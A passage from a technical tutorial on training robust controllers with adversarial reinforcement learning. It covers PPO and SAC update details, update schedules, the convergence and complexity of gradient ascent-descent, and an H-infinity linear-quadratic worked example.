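The adversary uses the same equations with −r, its own action w, and its own critics and bonus weight. Implementations usually adjust the bonus weight β during training to keep the entropy near a target. *UACER* and *RACER* set this target to minus the number of action dimensions. On the Walker-Run task, the target is −6 for the protagonist, which controls the motors, and −4 for the adversary, which applies forces to the feet.

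Entropy makes sign errors easy. With one joint critic of the protagonist's return, both bonuses enter the same target, and they need opposite signs:

y = r + γ [ Q′(s′, a′, w′) − β_P log π_θ(a′ | s′) + β_A log μ_φ(w′ | s′) ].

The adversary minimizes this total, so its entropy bonus must be subtracted. Jian and colleagues use separate critics but keep the reward r in both, and the adversary minimizes its own critic's value. But their printed target gives the adversary's entropy the same sign as the protagonist's, which penalizes the adversary for future randomness. Training the adversary to maximize return under −r avoids this problem.

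When rewards are rare, the training loop can include a relabeling step after collecting data and before updating either critic. In one task, a robot arm earns a reward only if it gets a block to its goal while a second arm interferes. For this task, hindsight experience replay relabels failed attempts in both players' data as if the place where the block ended up had been the goal.

### What changes with PPO and TRPO

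PPO and TRPO are on-policy methods, which learn from data that the current policies have just produced and then throw the data away. There is no replay buffer and no target network. The critic is usually a state-value function V(s), the expected return from s when both players follow their policies. The program uses it to compute an advantage A_t, which estimates how much better things went after step t than V(s_t) predicted. The two gradients are

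∇_θ J = E[ Σ_t γ^t A_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ]

∇_φ J = E[ Σ_t γ^t A_t ∇_φ log μ_φ(w_t | s_t) ].

Both players use the same advantage to update their policies, the protagonist by gradient ascent and the adversary by gradient descent. If a step went better than expected for the protagonist, the update makes the protagonist's command more likely and the adversary's disturbance less likely.

PPO limits how far each update goes. Let ρ_t be the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises

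E[ min( ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t ) ],

where clip holds ρ_t between the two limits. At ε = 0.2, a policy gains nothing more from making a good action over 20 per cent likelier. TRPO pursues the same aim by capping the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

The correct way to train the adversary with PPO is to reverse the sign of the advantage and then maximise the objective as usual. Giving the adversary the reward −r and running ordinary PPO does this automatically. Minimising PPO's original objective instead disables the clip. For example, suppose a disturbance has A = 1, so the adversary should make it less likely. Once ρ falls below 0.8, the minimum in the formula is ρ, so the objective keeps falling as ρ goes to zero and nothing stops the update. With the sign of the advantage reversed,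 the objective is flat below 0.8.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* trains its players this way, each with its own PPO update. The protagonist observes the tracking error, its previous commands and how close its controls are to their limits. The adversary observes the tracking error and the current change to the aerodynamic coefficients, which it can alter only gradually. A single critic given only one player's observations would therefore lack information relevant to the other.

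### When each player updates

The toy problem also illustrates two slower schedules. In one, the adversary takes five steps after each protagonist step, which moves w from 0.5 to −0.122. In the other, each player trains until it reaches its best response. The best response to w = 0.5 is a = 0.25, and the adversary's best response to that is w = −0.125.

The table also compares the number of simulator steps needed. The PPO column is based on 16,384 new steps for each update, as in the aircraft runs. When both players update simultaneously, they share this data. The replay column is based on one round of updates per simulator step or, when the players train in blocks, one update per step for the player being trained.

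| Schedule | Toy problem after one round | PPO: steps per protagonist update | Replay buffer: steps per protagonist update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simultaneous | (0.85, 0.30) | 16,384 | 1 |
| One-for-one alternation | (0.85, 0.315) | 32,768 | 1 |
| Five adversary steps per protagonist step | (0.85, −0.122) | 98,304 | 1 |
| Long blocks of equal length | (0.25, −0.125) | 32,768 | 2 |

With PPO, simultaneous updating needs the fewest trajectories because one set contains both players' actions. Alternation doubles the number needed, since the adversary must have new trajectories to respond to the protagonist's latest policy. With a replay buffer, alternation needs no extra trajectories, so there is little reason to avoid it.

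Extra adversary steps bring the adversary closer to a best response, so the protagonist trains against something closer to the worst case in the Stackelberg objective. With PPO, taking five adversary steps per protagonist step requires three times as much environment data as alternating single steps. With a replay buffer, the extra steps require only more computation, but taking five steps against the same critic also exploits its errors more. The evidence for this schedule is discouraging so far, since Tessler and colleagues got worse policies when they gave the adversary more updates.

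Long blocks are the easiest to program, since any standard library can train one player while the other stays frozen. However, the protagonist learns nothing while the adversary trains, which is half of the simulation if the blocks are equal. Jian and colleagues train the protagonist for M episodes and then the adversary for N, and leave both numbers to the designer.

The return normally rises and falls under this schedule. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (2026) trains a lander with PPO, first without disturbances and then with random ones, before introducing an adversary. The adversary finds disturbances that significantly degrade the frozen policy, even though they stay within the bounds of the random ones, and the protagonist then learns to counter them. The training curves alternate between these two phases. A return measured just after the protagonist's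 block is therefore at a high point of the cycle, and measuring after the adversary's block is fairer.

A "one-for-one" schedule can also involve many gradient steps per turn. In the aircraft runs, each PPO update makes ten passes over 16,384 steps in batches of 64, so one player takes 2,560 gradient steps before the other updates. *UACER* describes its schedule as alternating blocks of five 500-step episodes. If SAC makes its usual one update per step, each block has 2,500 gradient steps, about as many as in the aircraft runs. When comparing two papers' update ratios, it helps to count the gradient steps between switches.

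On the toy problem, all four schedules eventually reach the equilibrium at (0, 0), because Q curves downwards in a and upwards in w. Without that curvature, whether training converges can depend on the schedule.

### Settings in published runs

The SAC settings in the table come from two papers that share most of their authors and took their settings and code from an earlier method, QARL, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the values are good. The actors' learning rate is a third of the critics', which gives each critic time to adjust to changes in the policies it evaluates.

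A full SAC run takes 200 × 2 × 5 × 500 = 1 million simulator steps, half of them for each player. Each buffer holds a million transitions, so it never fills, and at the end of the run the protagonist is still sampling data collected against the first adversary. A smaller buffer would discard data from old opponents sooner but leave less data to learn from.

The PPO runs are much longer. They last 500 iterations and collect fresh data for each player, which comes to about 16.4 million steps. Each step covers 0.04 seconds of flight, so training one policy takes more than a week of simulated flying.

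The number of seeds is small in both columns. *Taming the Adversary*, which updates each player once per simulator step, uses 20 seeds, a number that is more practical on its two pendulum tasks.

| Setting | *UACER* and RACER | *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning method | SAC | PPO |
| Hidden layers | 3 layers of 256 units | 2 layers of 64 units |
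| Critics per player | 5 in UACER, 2 in RACER | 1 |
| Actor learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Critic learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Data per player per iteration | 5 episodes of 500 steps | 16,384 steps (8 simulators × 2,048) |
| Update ratio | Equal blocks | One PPO update each |
| Iterations | 200 | 100, 500 or 1,000 |
| Replay buffer | 1,000,000 transitions per player | None |
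| Warm-up | 5,000 transitions | None |
| Batch size | 256 | 64, with 10 passes over the data |
| Target-network rate τ | 0.005 | No target network |
| Entropy bonus | Initial weight 0.005, then automatic | 0 |
| PPO clip range ε | Not applicable | 0.2 |
| Seeds | 5 | 4, but 1 for the 1,000-iteration run |

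## Why gradient ascent-descent can circle, diverge or stop at the wrong point

Joint training can fail even when both players use the exact gradient of J at every step. Without sampling noise or critic errors, any failure comes from the update rule or from the shape of J, and examples with one parameter per player are enough to show how.

### Circling and spiralling

In the bracing game, let the robot brace left with probability (1 + θ)/2, and let the push come from the left with probability (1 + φ)/2. The robot's average score is then

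J(θ, φ) = θφ,

and the equilibrium is (0, 0), where both players choose sides at random. The slope of J is φ in the direction of θ, and θ in the direction of φ. A simultaneous update with step size η is therefore

θ′ = θ + ηφ and φ′ = φ − ηθ.

The squared distance from the equilibrium becomes

θ′² + φ′² = θ² + 2ηθφ + η²φ² + φ² − 2ηθφ + η²θ² = (1 + η²)(θ² + φ²).

Every step multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by √(1 + η²). At η = 0.1 the distance grows by about half a per cent per step, so after 100 steps the players are 1.64 times as far from the equilibrium as at the start. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) derives the same factor. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) explains the growth geometrically. The update direction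 is always tangent to the circle around the equilibrium that passes through the current point, so a step of any length ends outside that circle.

A smaller step size only slows the spiral. The distance grows by about 37 per cent per lap at η = 0.1 and by 3 per cent at η = 0.01. In the bracing game, clipping θ and φ to between −1 and 1 eventually stops the growth but not the circling. The robot drifts from nearly always bracing left to nearly always bracing right and back. At either extreme, an adversary that knows the robot's policy can hold the score close to −1.

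In an alternating update, the adversary responds to the protagonist's new parameter:

θ′ = θ + ηφ and φ′ = φ − ηθ′.

Bailey and colleagues found a quantity that this update preserves exactly. With equal step sizes it is E = θ² + φ² + ηθφ. To check this, use φ′ + ηθ′ = φ and then θ′ − ηφ = θ:

E′ = θ′² + φ′(φ′ + ηθ′) = θ′² + φ′φ = θ′² + φ² − ηθ′φ = θ′θ + φ² = θ² + ηθφ + φ² = E.

For η below 2, the points with a given E form an ellipse, so the players stay on it and never approach (0, 0). At η = 0.1 the ellipse is almost a circle, and the distance varies by only about 5 per cent. With many parameters and J = θᵀBφ, the condition is that η stays below 2 divided by the largest singular value of B, a limit that *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) also gives. (Both papers include the limit itself, but at η = 2 the one-parameter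 game goes from (1, 0) to (1, −2), (−3, 4), (5, −6) and onwards without bound.)

Gidel and colleagues prove that the average of the alternating iterates converges to (0, 0). However, the argument for averaging relies on J being concave in θ and convex in φ, so it gives no guarantee for averaging the weights of neural networks.

### A test for local convergence

Whether training converges near a stationary point, where both slopes are zero, depends on the second derivatives of J there. One simultaneous step multiplies a small deviation from the point by I + ηM, where

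M = [ J_θθ, J_θφ ; −J_φθ, −J_φφ ].

The semicolon separates the two rows. J_θφ, for example, is the matrix of second derivatives taken once in θ and once in φ. The lower row has minus signs because the adversary moves down the gradient.

Write an eigenvalue of M as λ = −p + iq. Here p measures how strongly the curvature of J pulls the players back, and q how fast they rotate around the point. The deviation shrinks if |1 + ηλ| < 1, which means

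(1 − ηp)² + η²q² < 1, or η < 2p / (p² + q²).

Training therefore converges from nearby starting points if p is positive for every eigenvalue and η is below the smallest of these limits. *The Numerics of GANs* (Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger, 2017) states this condition for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces data such as images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real examples. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) shows that alternating updates also converge from nearby starting points if every p is positive and the step size is small enough.

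The toy problem from the previous section, with Q = −a² + aw + w², has eigenvalues −2 ± i, so it converges for any η below 0.8. At η = 0.1 each step multiplies the distance to the origin by 0.81, which matches the move from (1, 0.5) to (0.85, 0.30). The bracing game has eigenvalues ±i, so p = 0 and no step size satisfies the condition.

Training can pass the test and still be impractically slow. If p = 0.1 and q = 1, the best step size halves the distance in about 140 steps. If p = 0.01, η must stay below 0.02, and halving the distance takes about 14,000 steps even with the best choice. Mescheder and colleagues computed the eigenvalues for a small GAN near the equilibrium and found that most were close to this case. A robot's return could have a different shape, but the training problem doesn't guarantee a large p.

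If p is negative for some eigenvalue, small deviations grow and training moves away from the point. If every p is zero, M alone does not determine what happens to small deviations, as *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) notes. In the bracing game, for example, simultaneous and alternating updates have the same M but behave differently.

### Stopping at a point that is not an equilibrium

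Kamalaruban and colleagues study an example in which gradients vanish at the wrong points:

J(θ, φ) = θ²φ² − θφ, with θ and φ between −2 and 2.

The slopes are φ(2θφ − 1) for the protagonist and θ(2θφ − 1) for the adversary. Both are zero at (0, 0), which is a Nash equilibrium because J = 0 whenever either parameter is zero. Both are also zero wherever θφ = 0.5. On that curve J is −0.25, its lowest possible value, so the adversary cannot do better, but the protagonist can. At (1, 0.5), it could raise J to 2 by switching to θ = −2. Gradient ascent leaves θ at 1 because J is at its minimum in θ there, so the slope is zero.

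To see where training leads, consider the continuous flow, the limit of very small steps:

dθ/dt = φ(2θφ − 1) and dφ/dt = −θ(2θφ − 1).

The squared distance from the equilibrium then changes at the rate

d(θ² + φ²)/dt = 2θφ(2θφ − 1) − 2φθ(2θφ − 1) = 0.

So the flow stays on a circle around (0, 0). The closest points to the origin on the curve θφ = 0.5 are θ = φ ≈ 0.71 and its mirror image, both at a distance of 1. A flow that starts closer than that never meets the curve and circles forever, while one that starts at a distance of 1 or more runs into the curve and stops. The limits at ±2 don't bring the flow to the origin either, because a flow sliding along them stays at least 2 away, so the flow is at the equilibrium only if it starts there.

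This conflicts with part of the paper. Under the formal theorem, the flow ends on the curve if it starts with θφ > 0.5. That is correct, although other starts, such as (1.5, −1), also end there. But according to the paper's verbal summary, the continuous-time dynamics will either get trapped at such points "or converge to NE" (the Nash equilibrium), depending on where they start. The paper's own proof shows that θ² + φ² is constant, which rules out convergence to the equilibrium. A possible explanation is that the experiments used finite steps, with which the extragradient method, a modified update rule, can approach the equilibrium.

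Plain simultaneous steps are worse because each one multiplies the squared distance from (0, 0) by 1 + η²(2θφ − 1)², so even a start near the equilibrium spirals outwards. From (0.1, 0.1) with η = 0.1, the players stop on the curve 2θφ = 1 after roughly 500 steps. Using curvature information does not solve the problem either. Kamalaruban and colleagues show that if each player divides its slope by its own second derivative, as in Newton's method, θφ never changes, so training cannot reach (0, 0) unless θφ is already zero.

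Reversing the sign of J produces a failure that is harder to notice. With J = θφ − θ²φ², training can stop at (0.5, 1), where J is 0.25, which looks better than the equilibrium value of 0. This time the adversary is stuck at its worst point, and if it switches to φ = −2, J drops to −2. A protagonist can therefore finish training with a good return because its adversary stopped learning.

Kamalaruban and colleagues argue that the chance of success shrinks exponentially with the number of parameter pairs that behave like this, because every pair has to start close enough to its equilibrium. This assumes that a real policy's return splits into many such independent pairs, and a two-parameter example cannot show that it does.

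### Local minimax points

Since a Nash equilibrium in the network parameters may not exist, as in J = sin(θ + φ), training needs another target. Jin and colleagues propose the local minimax point, a local version of the Stackelberg equilibrium. With the protagonist leading, (θ*, φ*) is a local minimax point if it satisfies two conditions:

- φ* is a local minimum of J(θ*, φ), so the adversary cannot gain from a small change.
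- For every sufficiently small radius ε, θ* is a local maximum of the worst case that the adversary can reach within ε of φ*.

Under the second condition, the protagonist's change is judged after the adversary has responded, not with the adversary held fixed as in a local Nash equilibrium. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) describes the leader, here the protagonist, as doing robust optimisation on an infinitesimal scale. Every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point, but the reverse is not true.

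If both slopes are zero, the following is enough to guarantee a local minimax point:

J_φφ is positive definite, and J_θθ − J_θφ J_φφ⁻¹ J_φθ is negative definite.

The second matrix is the curvature of J in θ once the adversary has adjusted. One of Jin and colleagues' examples, in the notation used here, is J = θ² − 5θφ + φ². With φ fixed at 0, the protagonist gains by moving away from θ = 0, so (0, 0) is not a Nash equilibrium. But if θ moves, the adversary's best response is φ = 2.5θ, which lowers J to −5.25θ², so the protagonist does best to stay at 0.

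The players' relative speed determines whether gradient ascent-descent can find this point. If the adversary's step size is k times the protagonist's, the real part of both eigenvalues has the sign of 1/k − 1. At equal speeds, the real part is zero and simultaneous updates spiral outwards. For any k above 1, the point is stable if the steps are small enough. Jin and colleagues prove more generally that, as k grows without limit, the stable points of gradient ascent-descent become exactly the local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases. For a fixed k, the two sets need not match, and training can settle at a point that is not a local minimax point.

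Even a local minimax point can be a bad place to stop. In J = θ²φ² − θφ, the points with θφ = 0.5 are local minimax points because, after any small change in θ, the adversary can restore θφ to 0.5 and J to −0.25. The protagonist's worst-case return is −0.25 for every θ at least 0.25 away from zero. It rises only when θ is closer to zero, reaching 0 at θ = 0, and a local criterion cannot detect this improvement.

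It is also possible for the best policy not to be a stationary point at all. Another of Jin and colleagues' examples is, in this notation,

J(θ, φ) = cos φ − 0.2θφ.

Let θ range from −1 to 1 and φ from −2π to 2π. The adversary has two good attacks, near φ = π and φ = −π, like pushes from opposite sides. The best policy is θ = 0, where both attacks give a return of −1. But if the adversary is at π, the slope of the return with respect to θ is −0.63, so the protagonist moves away from the best policy and towards θ = −1. The adversary stays near π because it would have to pass through less harmful values of φ to reach the other attack. Training ends with a return of about −0.39, but a new adversary that starts near −π lowers the same policy's return to −1.65. Restarting the adversary from several initialisations is the obvious way to detect this failure.

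Local minimax points may also not exist. When they do, a different algorithm might still be unable to find one in reasonable time.

### How hard the general problem is

Computer scientists have studied an even weaker goal, an approximate stationary point. This is a pair (θ, φ) at which no allowed move by either player would improve that player's result by more than ε, as estimated from the gradient. All the bad stopping points above meet this definition. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding such a point can still take a very large number of evaluations of J and its gradient. The table gives the number required when J is smooth and each player has d parameters.

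| Shape of J | Goal | Evaluations needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One player, any smooth shape | Approximate stationary point | At most on the order of 1/ε² |
| Concave in θ, convex in φ | Approximate global equilibrium | Polynomial in d and log(1/ε) |
| Any smooth shape in θ, convex in φ | Approximate local solution | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Any smooth shape in both | Approximate stationary point | Exponential in d in the worst case |

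The first row shows why training a single policy is much easier. Small gradient ascent steps keep raising J until the slope is nearly zero, so J measures progress. With two players, one raises J while the other lowers it, and there may be no such measure. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) links this absence to the tendency of two-player methods to cycle.

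The proof of the exponential lower bound constructs J so that any algorithm that finds a stationary point also solves a version of Brouwer's fixed-point problem, which is known to need exponentially many evaluations. The bound does not depend on any unproved conjecture and applies even to algorithms with unlimited computing time between evaluations.

Earlier, *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020) had shown that deciding whether even an approximate min-max point exists is NP-hard. It also placed the search for approximate local solutions among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but for which no fast general algorithm is known. However, that proof needed constraints linking the two players' choices. A protagonist and an adversary normally have separate limits, and the hardness of that case remained open until Bernasconi and Castiglioni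 settled it in February 2026. Two further results followed in the same year:

- Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, prove PPAD-hardness for quadratic objectives in which each variable appears in at most three terms.
- *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) shows that the problem is already hard in two dimensions. CLS is the class that captures gradient descent when the required accuracy is extremely fine. At ordinary accuracy a grid search solves a two-dimensional problem, so this result matters less for training robots.

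These theorems show that no method works quickly on every smooth J, so any guarantee of speed has to use some special structure in the problem. The theorems concern objectives built to be difficult, and a particular walking task may not be one of them.

### What is proved for Markov games

Zero-sum Markov games have such structure when each policy is a table that stores a separate probability for every action in every state. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) studies these games with finitely many states and actions. J is neither concave nor convex in the probabilities, but it has a property called gradient dominance. Against a fixed opponent, a policy with a nearly zero gradient is nearly a best response if the players visit the relevant states often enough. The players therefore cannot get stuck at stationary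 points like those on the curve θφ = 0.5.

Circling is still possible, since the bracing game is a Markov game with one state. Daskalakis and colleagues deal with this by making one player learn much more slowly than the other. If the protagonist's step size in the bracing game is a hundredth of the adversary's, and both are small, the players circle on a narrow ellipse. While φ swings between −1 and 1, θ stays within about 0.1 of zero, so the protagonist's worst-case score is about −0.1 instead of −1. The adversary's swings don't shrink, which is why the theorem guarantees a good policy only for the slower player.

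When the protagonist is the slower player, the theorem bounds the gap between the best possible worst-case return and the worst-case return of the current θ. Averaged over training, the expected gap is at most ε after a number of episodes that is polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the game. The step sizes are of order ε^10.5 for the protagonist and ε^6 for the adversary, so at ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the adversary's step size is about 30,000 times the protagonist's. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimise these rates, so they don't show which step sizes work in practice.

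The guarantee applies to a policy picked at random from the run, not to the last one. Daskalakis and colleagues left open whether the last policy converges, and *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (2022) cites later work that proves it does for variants of policy gradient in zero-sum Markov games.

Deep actor-critic training departs from the theorem's assumptions in several ways:

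- A neural network shares its parameters across states, so improving the action in one state can worsen it in another. Gradient dominance may then fail, and bad stationary points become possible again.
- The bound depends on how much more often the players visit a state than training episodes start there. A walking robot usually starts upright. If the states it passes through while stumbling are never starting states, the ratio is infinite and the bound is useless.
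- The theorem uses unbiased gradient estimates from complete episodes and requires both players to keep trying random actions. A learned critic gives biased estimates, and a Gaussian policy can become almost deterministic.
- The published runs in the previous section update the two players equally often and list one learning rate for both actors, while the theorem needs very unequal speeds.

One of the theorem's assumptions, that the game has some chance of stopping at each step, does carry over because discounting has the same effect. A discount factor of γ = 0.99 corresponds to a 1 per cent chance of stopping.

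The theorem by Daskalakis and colleagues and the result by Jin and colleagues both support using an adversary that learns faster than the protagonist. Tessler and colleagues got worse policies when they gave the adversary extra updates. Their finding does not contradict the theory, because their adversary followed the gradient of a learned critic, and the theory does not cover an adversary that becomes very good at exploiting the critic's mistakes.

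## A worked example in which training destabilises the controller

In the games considered so far, J has a finite value for every choice of the players' parameters. In control it may not, because an update can make the robot itself unstable, and an unstable system can have infinite cost. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this with a system that has a single number as its state and one parameter per player, so you can check nearly everything that goes wrong with a calculator. Their objective is a cost, so the protagonist tries to lower it and the adversary tries to raise it.

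### The system and its cost

The state x follows

x_{t+1} = 2.7 x_t − 0.45 u_t − 0.15 w_t,

where u is the protagonist's command and w the disturbance. With no command and no disturbance, the state grows 2.7-fold at every step. Both policies are linear, u = −Kx and w = −Lx, so K and L are the only parameters. Substituting them gives

x_{t+1} = m x_t, with m = 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L.

The system is stable if m lies between −1 and 1. Without an adversary, this holds for K between −8.22 and −3.78.

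Each step costs x² + u² − 2.0736w². The last term is the penalty from H-infinity control, with κ = 1.44, and it takes the place of a cap on the disturbance. Under the linear policies, the cost of a step is (1 + K² − 2.0736L²)x², and x² shrinks by a factor of m² each time. Summing the geometric series gives the total cost per unit of squared initial state:

V(K, L) = (1 + K² − 2.0736L²) / (1 − m²), valid while |m| < 1.

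For a fixed K, write a = 2.7 + 0.45K. Setting the slope of V in L to zero shows that the worst-case cost P is the smaller root of

P² − [92.16(1 − a²) + 1 + K²] P + 92.16(1 + K²) = 0,

where 92.16 is 2.0736/0.15². If the equation has no real root, the adversary can raise the cost without limit.

| K | Description | Cost without disturbance | Worst L | Cost at worst L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
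| −4.6 | Stable without an adversary | 36.7 | None | No finite value |
| −5.20 | Best without an adversary | 32.2 | 1.51 | 35.5 |
| −5.4957 | Nash equilibrium | 32.9 | 0.88 | 34.0 |
| −6 | Cancels the state in one step | 37.0 | 0 | 37.0 |
| −6.6 | Overcorrects | 48.1 | −2.56 | 54.1 |

The worst-case costs are net of the adversary's penalty. The equilibrium controller has a cost 2 per cent higher than the best ordinary controller without a disturbance and 4 per cent lower in the worst case. The controller at K = −4.6 seems to perform reasonably well in the third column, where it does better than the one at K = −6.

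### Starting from a controller that is merely stable

Suppose training starts at K = −4.6 and L = 0, and the adversary learns first. The system is initially stable, with m = 0.63. As L rises, m approaches 1 and the disturbance decays more slowly. The cost is 51 at L = 1, 103 at L = 2 and 513 at L = 2.4, and it grows without limit as L nears 2.47. The adversary's penalty also grows, but too slowly to prevent this. Reducing the step size does not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues ran the adversary's updates with a step size of 10⁻¹⁰, and the adversary still moved straight toward the unstable region.

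The training program also cannot rely on the cost to detect instability. At L = 2.6 the state grows by 2 per cent a step and the true cost is infinite, but the formula for V returns about −200. A program that solves for the cost without checking m will report an excellent result for the protagonist. Even a correctly summed cost can be finite when the controller is unstable. At L = 3.27 the penalty exactly cancels the other terms, so every step costs zero while the state grows by 12 per cent a step. Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi (2019) warned in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* that a finite cost is no evidence of stability in these games. The adversary's penalty removes a barrier that exists in the ordinary one-player problem with a positive cost on every state. In that problem, the cost rises to infinity at the edge of the stable region,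 which keeps gradient descent inside if the steps are small enough.

### A protagonist that profits from the adversary's penalty

A better starting point does not rescue training if the blocks are too long. At K = −6.6, the worst case is finite, and the adversary settles at L = −2.56. Now hold L there and let the protagonist learn. Its cost becomes

V(K, −2.56) = (K² − 12.6) / (1 − (2.316 + 0.45K)²).

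The adversary's penalty, 2.0736 × 2.56² ≈ 13.6 per unit of x², is subtracted from the protagonist's cost. Once K is above −3.55, this penalty exceeds the combined cost of the state and the protagonist's own commands, so each step has a negative cost. The protagonist then minimises its total cost by keeping the state large for as long as possible.

| K, with L fixed at −2.56 | m | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
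| −6.6 | −0.65 | 54.1 |
| −5 | 0.07 | 12.5 |
| −4 | 0.52 | 4.6 |
| −3.5 | 0.74 | −0.8 |
| −3 | 0.97 | −54 |

The cost keeps falling, without bound, as K approaches −2.92, where m reaches 1. Long before that, at K = −3.78, the controller stops being stable on its own. From there on, only the adversary's push keeps the state from growing. The adversary chose that push to aggravate a controller that overcorrects, but the same push helps a controller that corrects too little.

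Zhang and colleagues describe this run with 100 natural-gradient steps per player and a step size of 0.005 for the adversary. The natural gradient here is the ordinary gradient divided by the summed squares of the states visited. They report that the adversary converges within its 100 steps, but this cannot be right for exact gradients. At that step size, exact gradients move L by less than 0.02 per step, and L would reach only about −1.4. The protagonist's cost loses its minimum only when L falls below about −2.22, which takes the adversary about 260 steps, so this particular failure does not occur with shorter adversary blocks. The protagonist moves much faster and passes −2.92 after about 70 steps at the same step size.

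### The robust stability condition

The starting controller needs to be stable against the worst disturbance as well as stable on its own. For a general linear system x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + Cw_t, with cost weights Q on the state, R_u on the command and R_w on the disturbance, Zhang and colleagues call K robustly stabilising if A − BK is stable and the equation

P = Q + KᵀR_uK + (A − BK)ᵀ P̃ (A − BK), where P̃ = P + PC(R_w − CᵀPC)⁻¹CᵀP,

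has a smallest positive semidefinite solution P for which R_w − CᵀPC is positive definite. The second requirement says that the penalty outweighs what the adversary gains from pushing harder. Under this condition, the adversary's problem has a finite optimum and a unique stabilising solution. In one dimension, the equation for P is the quadratic above.

The condition has an equivalent form in H-infinity control. Treat the controlled system as a device that turns disturbances into an output, here the state and command weighted by their costs. The H-infinity norm is the largest factor by which the device can amplify the size of a disturbance, with size measured by the square root of the sum of squares and the disturbance weighted by R_w. K is robustly stabilising exactly when this norm is below 1. For the scalar system,

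‖T(K)‖∞ = √(1 + K²) / (9.6 (1 − |2.7 + 0.45K|)) < 1.

The factor 1/(1 − |a|) is the sum 1 + |a| + |a|² + …, which is how the effects of the pushes add up when their timing is the worst possible. The norm is 1.33 at K = −4.6, 0.86 at −5.20, 0.75 at the equilibrium and 0.95 at −6.6. The robustly stabilising controllers are those with K between about −6.66 and −4.95, a little over a third of the range that is stable without an adversary. For larger systems, a standard numerical routine computes the norm from the matrices, and engineers can also estimate it from data.

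Ordinary training provides a safe start here because −5.20 is inside the range, but this depends on the penalty. If R_w is 1.2 instead of 2.0736, the adversary is penalised less for each push, and the norm at −5.20 rises to 1.13. Robustly stabilising controllers still exist (K = −6 has a norm of 0.83), but the best ordinary controller is no longer one of them.

### The double-loop algorithm and its guarantee

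Zhang and colleagues propose an algorithm that lets the adversary finish before each small step by the protagonist:

1. Start from a robustly stabilising K.
2. Hold K fixed and run natural-gradient ascent on L from L = 0 until it reaches the worst case, L(K).
3. Take one natural-gradient descent step on K, with L held at L(K).
4. Return to step 2.

They prove that if the protagonist's step size is at most 1/(2‖R_u + BᵀP̃B‖), with P̃ computed for the starting controller, every later K is also robustly stabilising, without projection or an explicit constraint. K converges to the equilibrium controller at a rate of O(1/N), where N is the number of protagonist steps, so reducing the error bound tenfold takes ten times as many steps. The adversary's inner loop converges faster, with its error shrinking by at least a constant factor per step.

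From K = −6.6, the step-size limit in the scalar system is about 0.018. At that step size, the protagonist's first step takes K to −5.78. Moving in this direction led to instability when L stayed fixed, but now the adversary's worst disturbance changes in response, from L = −2.56 to L = 0.40, and the protagonist no longer gains by letting the state grow. The next two steps reach −5.66 and −5.59, and each later step removes about 40 per cent of the remaining distance to −5.4957. This is faster than the O(1/N) bound guarantees. Zhang and colleagues also note that convergence near the equilibrium is faster in general.

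The order of the loops agrees with the two-timescale results for tabular games, where the protagonist also has to be the slower player. The linear guarantee is stronger in one respect, because it covers every policy during training as well as the final one, which matters if training takes place on a physical machine.

### Repairing a bad starting controller

A controller that fails the condition can often be repaired to meet it. The repair starts by lowering the H-infinity norm directly, without playing the game. It changes each entry of K slightly up and down, measures the norm both times, and moves K in the direction that reduces the norm.

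Zhang and colleagues applied this repair to K = −4.6 with a step size of 0.007. The formula for the norm implies that K enters the robustly stabilising range after about 55 steps. They then switched to the game, with the players taking turns to make one gradient step each, and training converged to the equilibrium. The same repair, using noisy measurements of the norm, also made all their update schemes converge on a larger system where every scheme had failed without it.

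They had no proof that the repair always works. The norm is neither convex nor smooth as a function of K. In the scalar system it has a kink at its minimum, K = −6, so its slope does not shrink as K approaches that value. Soleymani and Jaillet (2026) have since proved, in *Algorithmic Optimality Guarantees for Nonsmooth $H_\infty$ Output-Feedback Policy Search*, that a nearly stationary point is also nearly optimal on suitable bounded sets of controllers. This gives convergence rates for policy search on the norm. Their setting is broader than this one because the controller may see only a measurement of the state. *Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Convex Liftings* (2026) seeks such rates for controllers that see the full state and, like the repair, uses only evaluations of the norm. A method that nearly minimises the norm will find a robustly stabilising controller if one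 exists with some margin to spare.

### What remains open for simultaneous updates

Solving the adversary's problem before every protagonist step takes a lot of computation, and most deep methods don't do it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested simultaneous updates with equal step sizes. To their surprise, these worked well from robustly stabilising starts, though they sometimes failed from other starts. With several adversary steps per protagonist step, some runs failed even from a robustly stabilising start. The researchers leave open which starting points are safe for simultaneous updates and whether such updates converge globally.

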